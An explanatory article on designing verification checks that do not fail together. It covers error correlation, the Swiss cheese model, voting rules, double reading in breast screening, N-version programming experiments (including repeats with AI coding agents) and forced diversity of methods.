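# How to design independent checks that do not fail together

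## What does it mean for checks to fail together?

A check, or verification layer, is any step that can stop or flag a result before someone relies on it. Examples include testing software before release, auditing a company's accounts, having a second radiologist look at an X-ray, and using an AI model to grade another model's answers. Every check misses some faults. People usually add a second check to catch what the first misses, but this works less well the more the two miss the same faults. Engineers, doctors, economists and lawyers all faced this problem before AI developers began using models to check other models.

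Suppose two employees each read the draft of a shop's new price list before it is printed, and the draft lists a £480 heater at £48. Each reader is a check. A *failure mode* of a check is a condition under which it is likely to pass something it should stop. One reader skims when she is tired, so a draft that arrives late on a Friday is a failure mode for her. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term in much the same way for techniques meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. If she misses the error but her colleague catches it, the shop loses nothing. A *joint failure* occurs when both of them miss it and the list is printed with the wrong price.

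### What two checks can share

Readers who overlook the price in good faith make an honest error. A reader who notices it but keeps quiet, because the manager who drew up the list also decides on her promotion, is a case of *capture*. Capture occurs when money, access, career prospects, loyalty or dependence on the checked party distorts the checker's judgement. The two can overlap, since someone who would rather not find a mistake may not look very hard. The distinction still matters because more time and better training reduce honest error but do little to reduce capture.

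A *common cause* is something several checks share that can make them all fail at once. It may be evidence. If both readers compare the draft with a supplier's spreadsheet that already contains the wrong price of £48, they will confirm the mistake however carefully they read. It may be a method. Two people who read for spelling and layout will both pass a wrong price, even if they have the right figure in front of them. Or it may be an interest, as when both readers depend on the same manager.

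The same headings fit automated checks. When a single AI model writes a program, defends it against attack and then tests it, all three jobs share one method, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that some defects will therefore escape every stage. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, recommends safeguards with partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted sensor or map cannot defeat them all. Observations and models closely match evidence and method. Authority is close to interest, because the party being checked can overrule a check that reports to it.

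### The arithmetic of two checks

Let p1 be the share of faulty items that the first check passes, and p2 the share that the second passes. Let ρ (rho) be their error correlation, which measures how much more often the two err on the same items than chance would produce. It is 0 when there is no linear association between their errors and 1 when the errors are identical. Then:

joint failure = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

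*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives this formula for pairs of AI models that judge the same claims, and calls the joint failure "false agreement". The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each check scores 1 if it passes a faulty item and 0 if it stops the item. The covariance of the two scores is the rate at which both are 1, minus p1·p2. It also equals ρ times the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a score that can only be 0 or 1 is √(p(1−p)). Setting the two expressions equal gives the formula. The first term is the rate of joint failure that chance alone would produce, and the second is the additional joint failure from shared weaknesses.

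Suppose a thousand wrong prices reach two readers, one of whom passes 10% of them and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both readers pass 0.5% of the prices, or five. At ρ = 0.3, they both pass about 2.5%, or twenty-five. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations around 0.3 between language models, so this value is not extreme. The joint failure rate cannot exceed the smaller of p1 and p2, which is 5% here, because two checks cannot both pass more faults than the better one passes alone.

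At that limit the weaker reader adds nothing, because she misses every price that the stronger reader misses. With independent errors she would have caught 90% of those prices, and at ρ = 0.3 she catches about half. Each reader's accuracy is the same in all these cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart by testing each reader separately.

The worst case here corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.69. A correlation of 1 would require the two readers to make exactly the same errors, and so to have equal error rates. When one check is much better than the other, a correlation that looks moderate can therefore be close to the maximum. Ideally, the correlation is negative, meaning that each check is strongest where the other is weak and the joint failure rate is below p1·p2.

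Replacing a checker with a less accurate one can reduce joint failures if the new checker's errors are independent. One of the shop's readers misses 5% of wrong prices, and her errors correlate with her colleague's at 0.3. If a newcomer who misses 20% but whose errors are independent replaces her, joint failure drops from about 2.5% to 2%. If the newcomer misses 30%, joint failure is 3%, which is higher than with the original reader. Gorbett and colleagues note that lower correlation does not guarantee fewer joint failures, since a more diverse checker may also be less accurate.

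All of this assumes that somebody knows which prices were wrong. Day to day, the shop sees only that its two readers agreed, which could mean that both were right or that both missed the same error.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

*Defence in depth* is the practice of stacking several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. The psychologist James Reason (2000) gave the best-known picture of it in *Human error*, comparing the protective layers to slices of Swiss cheese. The layers may be alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as surgeons and pilots, or written procedures. Each has holes that open, close and move, and an accident normally happens only when holes in many slices briefly line up.

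Dung and Mai compare a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they will all fail together only once in ten billion cases, which makes layering attractive. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they will all fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection and the ten combined are ten times as likely to fail as the single technique. Dung and Mai also ask which methods of aligning AI systems share failure modes, and tentatively conclude that many do.

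Real stacks lie between these extremes, and even a rare shared cause can make all the layers far more likely to fail together. Suppose that something such as a power cut disables all ten layers at once in 1% of cases, and that they otherwise fail independently, with each layer's overall failure rate still at 10%. All ten now fail together in about 1% of cases, a hundred million times as often as under full independence. Yet the correlation between any two layers is only about 0.09, which an investigator comparing pairs could easily dismiss as noise. For a deep stack, searching for common causes is therefore more useful than tabulating pairwise correlations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains of layered defences that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's worth is hard to state because it depends on which causes of failure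 the layer shares with the others.

In Reason's account, the holes are less random than the picture suggests. He traces them partly to active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system, and partly to *latent conditions*, which arise from earlier decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures. His examples of latent conditions include understaffing, fatigue, time pressure and untrustworthy alarms. These conditions can lie dormant for years, and understaffing in a hospital may well weaken the surgeon, the nurse and the paperwork together. Reason also observes that the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is involved, so changing the staff may not remove the holes. An active failure can also breach several layers, as at Chernobyl, where the operators broke procedure and switched off one safety system after another.

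The model is less useful for understanding capture. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the model draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. In an accident, the holes line up by chance, but a party that wants a result to pass can look for holes or pay someone to make them.

### Veto or majority vote

When any single check can stop a result, the joint failure that matters is every check passing the same fault. The price list works this way, because either reader can hold it back. In systems that take a majority vote, a fault can get through even if some of the checks catch it.

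The choice between the two rules depends on false alarms. Safety engineers distinguish a dangerous failure, in which a protective system does not respond to a real hazard, from a spurious trip, in which it acts when there is no hazard. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) defines both terms. A veto makes dangerous failures rarer and spurious trips more common. The table shows both effects for three independent checks, each of which misses 10% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound items.

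| Rule | Faults that pass | Sound items stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three can stop | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must object | 2.8% | 0.7% |

With perfectly correlated errors every row would read 10% and 5%, and the choice of rule would make no difference.

Breast screening shows how many false alarms a veto can add in practice. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) reports on 99,013 Dutch mammograms. Two radiologists read each one without seeing the other's opinion, and either could recall the woman for further tests. The first readers alone found 616 cancers and raised 2,312 false alarms. Adding the second readers brought the totals to 698 cancers and 2,842 false alarms, which is between six and seven extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. Coolen and colleagues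 acknowledge that the first readers knew a second would follow, and might have read differently if they had been working alone.

Another 162 cancers were found before the next screening round, about two years later. Some had probably grown in the meantime. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, reviewers who go back to the earlier images can see only 20–25% of such cancers. For the rest, both radiologists relied on the same images, which did not show the disease, so a third radiologist reading them would probably not have helped.

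Many screening programmes soften the veto by sending cases to a meeting when the readers disagree. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, reviewed 815 women whose readers had disagreed. A strict veto would have meant recalling all of them. The meetings recalled 312, of whom 40 had cancer. Recalling fewer women carries some risk, since two studies found more cancers between screening rounds among women whose cases a meeting had dismissed than among women whom both readers had cleared.

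Majority voting suits systems in which a needless stop is dangerous. An airliner, for example, must keep flying when one computer disagrees with two others. In triple modular redundancy, a standard engineering design, three modules do the same job and the system works as long as no more than one fails. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026) describes the Boeing 777's three flight-computer channels, each with three dissimilar computing lanes. The design therefore does not rely on three copies of the same lane.

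A majority is only one threshold, and often a poor one. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows that adding voters leads a majority towards the right answer only if each voter judges more than half of faulty items and more than half of sound items correctly. Otherwise, the share of voters who must object to stop an item should lie between the rate at which voters flag sound items and the rate at which they flag faulty ones. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (Wolf, Krause and colleagues, 2015) tested such thresholds on independent readings by 101 radiologists. A single radiologist caught 76% of cancers on average and wrongly recalled 34% of the women without cancer. Groups of five could catch 86% of cancers at about the same false-alarm rate, or cut false alarms to 23% while catching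 about as many cancers as a single radiologist.

AI judges often fail to meet the condition that Marshall and colleagues set. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models judge feedback on students' faulty programs. The models recognised good feedback over 96% of the time, but most caught less than a quarter of the bad feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the bad feedback. When four objections were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the good feedback. It still missed nearly seven in ten bad items, because changing the threshold cannot recover a fault that almost every judge overlooks. Adding judges may not help much either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the size of an AI jury matters less than the dependence between its members' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective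 Votes* (2026), a panel of nine provided about as much information as two independent judges would.

If another check of the same kind adds so little, the second check has to differ from the first in a way that matters. One claim is that it should answer a different question, using other evidence or another method. For example, someone at the shop could look up what the heater sold for last year instead of rereading the draft. Another claim is that the checker should have different incentives, which here means finding a reader whose promotion the manager does not control. The third is that, where checks are automated, a person should keep the *power to refuse*, meaning the authority and practical ability to stop an automated conclusion from taking effect. That person adds protection only if they sometimes notice problems the automated checks did not catch and are willing to act on them.

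## Why do checkers who work separately make the same mistakes?

Two checkers who are kept apart, like the Dutch radiologists, cannot copy each other's mistakes, but they can still make the same ones. Software engineers have measured how often this happens, because they can run many programs on the same inputs and count the failures.

Much of the evidence comes from *N-version programming*, a method that Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s. N people or teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All N versions then run, and a majority vote decides the output, so each version is a check on the rest. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, the majority will be wrong on about three inputs in a million.

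By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Swedish State Railways used a similar pair around Gothenburg, where a disagreement turned the signals red. Some supporters thought that each program would now need less testing, and someone even suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. All these plans relied on the assumption that separately written programs would rarely fail together, which nobody had tested rigorously.

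### The Knight and Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tests whether programs written separately fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a small anti-missile program in Pascal from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar points, evaluates 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions only by email.

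Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all the programs.

Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from the reference program's. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and they estimated that a million such events corresponded to about twenty years of use.

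Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. At least three programs failed on more than half of the 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them.

The common faults all involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching does not easily explain them. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would probably not have shared any failures.

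One of the common faults concerned three points on a straight line. A programmer can detect this case by measuring the angle at one point between the directions to the other two. The angle is zero if the other two lie on the same side and 180 degrees if they lie on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This oversight caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another because the surrounding code differed, but the first program also failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail.

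Identical mistakes do not always make programs fail together. Four students wrote programs that compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent on paper but unreliable when a computer rounds its numbers. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made programs fail together on only eight inputs.

Knight and Leveson considered two main explanations. Some parts of the task may be harder than others, and when they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Compilers and tests may also catch individual slips more easily than widespread misconceptions, which could explain why about half of the faults they found involved two or more programs. If so, testing would improve every program but leave the remaining faults more alike.

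### The difficulty function

The first explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed mathematically, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, that this makes programmers tend to fail together even if they never communicate. Their model uses what later writers call the *difficulty function*, θ(x), which is the probability that a randomly chosen program, written by a given method, fails on input x.

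Suppose that half of the wrong prices on the shop's list are obvious, like the £480 heater listed at £48, and that 10% of readers miss each one. The other half are plausible, like a £43 kettle listed at £34, and 50% of readers miss each of those. The shop picks two readers at random and has them check the list separately.

The two readers are independent on any particular price. Each misses 10% of glaring errors and 50% of plausible ones, so both miss a glaring error 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and a plausible one 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). The two kinds of error are equally common, so each reader misses 30% of errors overall. Both readers miss 13% of errors, the average of 1% and 25%, rather than the 9% (0.3 × 0.3) they would both miss if they were independent across all errors.

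The extra four percentage points arise because a wrong price that one reader misses is more likely to be hard to spot. When the first reader misses an error, there is a five in six chance that it was a plausible one. The chance that the second reader also misses it therefore rises from 30% to about 43%, although neither reader has influenced the other.

The same reasoning works for any number of inputs. Write E for the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. One checker fails with probability E[θ], and two separate checkers both fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies, is the average squared distance from the mean:

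Var(θ) = E[(θ − E[θ])²] = E[θ²] − (E[θ])²

The variance of θ, E[θ²] − (E[θ])², is an average of squares and cannot be negative, so E[θ²] ≥ (E[θ])². The two sides are equal only if every input that can occur is equally hard. The variance is also the additional joint failure in the formula for two checks given earlier. For the two readers it is 0.04, which corresponds to an error correlation ρ of about 0.19.

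How much this matters depends on how difficulty is spread across inputs. In a mild example from Eckhardt and Lee, there are two inputs, and 40% of programs get the first wrong and 60% get the second wrong. Two programs then fail together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if their failures were independent. A few hard inputs among many easy ones have a much larger effect. In an invented example from *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), every program handles 99% of inputs correctly, and between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each of the rest. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37%, so the second program prevents only about a third of the failures. If failures were independent, it would prevent more than 99% of them.

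A low failure rate does not show that programs fail independently, since very good programs may all fail on the same rare inputs. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how this affects a majority vote, using a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average on two inputs in ten thousand. If the programs failed independently, five versions would bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion. With the variation in difficulty they assumed across inputs, it took 17 versions. On inputs that most programmers get wrong, adding versions makes the vote less reliable, because most of the versions are likely to be wrong.

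These results are averages over randomly chosen programs, so a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs. The model also overstates the benefit of working separately, because it assumes that programmers share only the task and the range of methods they might use. Real teams also share textbooks and corrections to the specification. Forced diversity aims to make the methods themselves differ, which may avoid the problem.

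### Objections to the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment as a test of N-version programming. They described the programming process as casual, and thought that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. An experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) used a 64-page specification, and its researchers found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults in Knight and Leveson's programs.

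In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than any published for a UCLA experiment. The students had tested their own work before the 200 acceptance tests, which served only as an entry check. The longer specification prescribed which algorithms and data structures the UCLA programmers should use, which would tend to make their programs more alike.

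They also objected to counting identical faults, because a vote fails whenever most versions are wrong on the same input, even if their faults differ. Many joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the programs. The UCLA researchers had not published a test of whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict, but a team led by David Eckhardt of NASA ran one on 20 programs from four universities. The team included Kelly and used a development process close to UCLA's. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, which is stronger evidence than either side's arguments about method.

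The criticism about students is harder to settle, because all these experiments used them. Knight and Leveson point to an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience, whose faults led to failures on the same inputs as those of a Virginia student with none, but that is only one person. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post, notes that later experiments with human programmers had much lower error rates and suggests that the use of students explains the difference. Lower error rates would not make the remaining errors independent, though. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied and did not know whether it would extend to other programs.

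### Are several versions still worth having?

Voting can prevent many failures even when they are far from independent. Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version design versus one good version* that several versions are more reliable than a single "good" one and cost-effective in the long run, especially where failure is expensive.

The 1986 programs give this argument some support. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote of three failed on about 40. Voting therefore prevented most failures, but it would have failed on only about one input in a million if the programs had failed independently at the same rates.

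An average can mislead a buyer who needs one particular system. Littlewood and colleagues point out that some of the three-program combinations were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. Six programs never failed, so anyone who had chosen one of them would have gained nothing from a vote. But all 27 had passed their acceptance tests, so a buyer could not have known which six to choose. Littlewood and colleagues regard diversity partly as insurance against getting an unusually bad program.

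Whether a backup version of a program is worth its price depends on what else the money could buy. In one experiment with professional programmers, a backup version masked about 70% of the main version's failures. Spending the same money on the main version might have improved it by as much, but Littlewood and colleagues found too little public data to tell.

Aircraft makers have made different choices about separately written software. Airbus used it in several aircraft. Boeing gave the 777 dissimilar processors but decided against separately written software, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers. Those conversations help to catch errors in the requirements that would otherwise end up in every version. *Reasoning about the Reliability* reports that the Airbus systems have been used very extensively with apparently no critical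 failure. That record is reassuring, but we cannot tell from it how much of the safety came from diversity.

### Repeating the experiment with AI

AI models have made it cheap to write several versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that can write, run and correct programs. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The systems used 23 language models between them, and each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust.

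Of the 69 programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven programs never failed on these inputs, and 21 failed at least once. Twenty-one programs also failed in 1986, although Ron and colleagues mistakenly give that number as 24.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected under independence. This ratio is lower than the tenfold excess of 1986 because of one very poor program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Without it, the programs would still have failed together on at least 419 inputs, against about 30 expected.

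Most of these failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the programs treated points that fit as if they did not. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs had failed at least once. In 81 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

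They also found that the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, although Knight and Leveson had believed that none of their common faults came from ambiguity. This ambiguity explains only a small part of the AI programs' failures. The circle mistake was a misunderstanding of a clear instruction.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The results can be set beside those of the earlier experiments:

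| Experiment | Programs | Failures per million inputs, average program | Failures per million inputs, average vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986, two universities | 27 | 700 | 40 |
| NASA, four universities | 20 | 6,000 | 200 |
| 2026, AI coding agents | 48 | 387 | 131 |

Much of the drop from an average of 387 failures for single programs to 131 for voting groups came from outvoting the one very poor program, although Ron and colleagues take the drop as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. Without that program, the average for single programs is about 173, not far above 131. About 68% of the groups never failed, but those that did averaged about 416 failures, almost exactly the number of inputs affected by the shared mistake. Voting removed the unusual errors but not the common one. Choosing the right agent would have worked better here, since none of the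 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests ever failed.

All of this concerns one small program with an unusual amount of geometry. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues report a much broader study in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026). They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They chose problems of moderate difficulty and discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests.

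For each pair of solutions, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If one solution fails 6 tests out of 30 and another fails 5, the number of shared failures expected by chance is 6 × 5 / 30, or one. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would predict. The figure rose to 71.8% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. This calculation treats all tests within a group as equally hard, so part of the measured dependence may come from the variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described, which would affect the vote in the same way.

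The gains from voting were small. Nogueira and colleagues measured reliability as the share of cases in which a program, or a vote, passed every test for a problem. Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. These gains were 43% and 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all three programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 27% of the gain expected from independent failures. Mixing languages helped less than mixing models, and varying the prompt, such as by asking for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference.

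No combination of models was more reliable than the best model alone. The strongest pair reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS, one of the pair, reached 0.98 by itself. Newer models might combine better, because the study left out the largest models available and its stronger models had more distinctive failures than its weaker ones. However, solutions from the same strong model tended to fail together.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs by hand to see what had gone wrong. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most shared one error. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, but these programs relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size. Comparing only the test results would have suggested many different weaknesses.

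## Is a different question worth more than a second opinion?

A proofreader at the shop judges whether a price looks right. Someone who compares it with last year's price answers a different question, whether it has changed more than it should. *Forced diversity* means requiring checkers to use different methods, not just to work separately. It helps only if the methods miss different faults, and changing the programming language often didn't have that effect for the AI coding agents.

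### How two methods combine

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to forced diversity. The original model assumes that every programmer uses the same method, so it has a single difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller gave each method its own difficulty function, so an input that causes most programs written with one method to fail may be easy for those written with another. They treated a method as a series of decisions and showed that programs are more likely to behave differently when the decisions behind them differ.

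In Littlewood and Miller's model, using different methods makes it less likely that several versions will fail together. In theory, the versions can even fail together less often than independent ones would. For systems that need only one working version, Littlewood and Miller found the best way to divide the versions among the methods. For majority votes among three versions, they found no simple rule that didn't rely on assumptions nobody could verify in practice.

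The same reasoning applies to machinery. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes an emergency cooling system with two pumps of the same type, either of which is enough on its own. Conditions that are hard on one pump are hard on the other, so the two tend to fail together. Two different types of pump may have different weaknesses, and the pair can then be more reliable than two pumps that fail independently.

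Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the model to finding faults in a single program, which is closer to checking a price list. Write θA(i) for the probability that one round of method A misses fault i, and θB(i) for the same probability under method B. E is now the average over all faults, weighted by how likely each one is to be present. If the two rounds do not influence each other, the share of faults that remains is:

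- E[θA²] after two rounds of A
- E[θB²] after two rounds of B
- E[θA·θB] after one round of each

The definition of covariance splits the last of these into two parts:

E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The first part is the share of faults that would remain if the two methods missed them independently. The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If the shop repeats one method, the variance of that method's difficulty function replaces the covariance. A variance can't be negative, so repeating a method never does better than the independence estimate. Combining two methods does better when their covariance is negative.

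Each of the shop's readers misses 10% of obvious errors and 50% of plausible ones, or 30% overall. Two readers together miss 13%. Suppose the comparison with last year's prices catches every wrong price on products the shop already sold and none on new products. If new products account for 30% of the wrong prices, the comparison misses 30%, the same as one reader, but repeating it would find nothing more.

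How well one reader and one comparison work together depends on what the errors on new products look like. If they are all obvious, the reader catches most of them and only 3% of all errors get past both checks. If half are obvious and half plausible, 9% get through, the same as if the two checks failed independently. If all are plausible, the comparison fails on the errors that the reader finds hardest, so 15% get through, and the shop would have done better to hire a second reader. This last case is realistic because nobody at the shop has a firm idea of what a new product should cost.

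### When mixing methods is sure to help

Littlewood and colleagues proved that mixing wins if the two methods are equally good when repeated. Their proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product:

E[θA·θB] ≤ √(E[θA²]·E[θB²])

If two rounds of A leave the same share of faults as two rounds of B, the right-hand side equals that share. One round of each therefore leaves no more than that, and leaves less unless every fault is as hard to find with A as with B.

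The average of (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, because it is an average of squares. Expanding the square gives E[θA²] + E[θB²] ≥ 2E[θA·θB]. When the two terms on the left are equal, each must be at least E[θA·θB]. This argument does not require a negative covariance, so mixing the two methods can work better than repeating one, even when both are likely to miss many of the same faults.

The shop's reader and comparison do not meet the condition, which concerns two rounds of each method. Each misses 30% of faults when used once, but two readers together miss 13% and two comparisons still miss 30%. The inequality still guarantees that a mix is never worse than repeating the worse method. A mix may be worse than repeating the better one, especially if one method is much stronger. If A misses 1% of every kind of fault and B misses 40%, two rounds of A miss 0.01% of faults and one round of each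 misses 0.4%.

With more than two methods, Littlewood and colleagues recommend spreading the effort as evenly as possible. For example, someone who has three methods and can run five rounds should use two of the methods twice and the third once, rather than one method three times and the others once each. This again assumes that the methods are equally effective, both alone and in combination.

Finding the most faults may not prevent the most failures, because some faults cause failures every day and others almost never do. The formulas also work if each fault is weighted by how often it makes the program fail. A method that finds many faults that rarely cause failures can score well on the number of faults found but poorly once they are weighted this way.

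### The railway-signalling experiment

Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to an earlier experiment by psychologists. Visits to railway-signalling contractors had suggested that reading a program's code and testing it tended to reveal different faults. But at those sites the two kinds of work were not independent, and staff differed in expertise.

The psychologists therefore recruited 88 computer science students and taught them the principles of signalling. They then trained half to check code and half to do functional testing, or running a program to see whether it behaves as it should. Each student examined two simulated signalling programs. The psychologists had planted eight faults in each program, taken from those found at the contractors, and either method could reveal any of them. After some exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

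The share of students who missed a fault gives an estimate of its difficulty for that method. One fault in Program 2 escaped 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers, while another escaped 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers. Littlewood and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how many faults two rounds of work would leave:

| Faults left after | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
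|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds of code checking | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| One round of each | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| One round of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |

In Program 2, the faults that were hard for checkers tended to be easier for testers, so the combination missed fewer faults than it would have if the two methods had failed independently. In Program 1, the covariance between the two groups' difficulties was slightly positive and the gain was smaller, but one round of each method was still better than two rounds of either. Checkers missed fewer faults than testers in both programs, so a manager who judged each method on its own would have chosen two rounds of checking over the more effective combination.

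Part of the difference came from one type of fault. Signalling engineers use a rule to convert the permitted train directions on a track plan into computer-readable labels. They made mistakes both when writing these labels and when independently checking labels written by others. In the experiment, checkers missed 70% of the faults involving these labels, while testers missed 29%. For all other faults, checkers missed 33% and testers missed 55%. Someone checking a label has to apply the same rule as its author and may make the same mistake, whereas a tester can notice that the program behaves wrongly.

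The experiment used only sixteen faults, and its participants were students. No student's work was checked by a second person, so the figures for two rounds depend on the assumption that the rounds would not influence each other. The covariance also had opposite signs in the two programs, so the size of the gain would be hard to predict for a third program.

Littlewood and colleagues also considered a new program in which half of the faults involve the labels. They calculated that two rounds of testing would leave 19.2% of its faults and one round of each method would leave 19.4%, so repetition would do slightly better despite a negative covariance. But this calculation treats all faults of the same type as equally hard to find, which makes repetition look better than it is. With the variation seen within each type in the experiment, two rounds of testing would leave about 23%, while the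 figure for the mix would hardly change. Repeating a strong method can beat a mix in principle, but the railway data do not provide an example.

### One guard for each kind of fault

All these averages assume that both checks take place. Suppose one specialist at the shop catches 90% of obvious errors and no plausible ones, and another catches 90% of plausible errors and no obvious ones. Together they miss 10% of errors. Two generalists who each miss 30% of both kinds would together miss 9% if they err independently on each price, so the two pairs look almost equally good.

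The two pairs differ when one person is ill or gives in to pressure. The remaining generalist misses 30% of all errors, while the remaining specialist misses 55%, including every error of the kind her colleague would have caught. A manager who wants to get a plausible overcharge past the specialists needs to influence only one of them. It would get past the generalists only if both missed it or kept quiet.

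Checks that answer wholly different questions cover more kinds of fault, but may leave only one check to catch each kind. In the extreme case, each fault can be caught by at most one of the two methods. This matters in practice when AI systems write mathematical proofs, although Littlewood and colleagues, who call it "complete disjointness", dismiss it in a footnote as having no practical relevance.

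### Safety arguments with two legs

Two checks can also test the same claim in different ways. Safety engineers sometimes support a single claim, such as a limit on how often a reactor's shutdown software may fail, with two separate lines of evidence, called *legs*. One leg might be statistical testing and the other a mathematical verification of the program. Each leg supports the whole claim, so if one fails, the other still provides some support.

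In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a probability model to see how much a second leg adds to an argument. In one fairly plausible example, the second leg cut the remaining doubt about the claim to a third. In other cases, a second leg that fully supported the claim left less confidence in it than the first leg alone. They did not say how often this would happen when experts judge real systems.

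A simpler example shows how a second passing result can lower confidence. Suppose an assessor thinks a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Both legs rely on the same specification, and there is a 10% chance that it contains an error that makes both legs pass any system. If the specification is sound, each leg independently passes 70% of safe systems and 1% of unsafe ones. After the first leg passes the system, the assessor should be about 87% confident that it is safe. After the second leg also passes it, that confidence should drop to about 84%.

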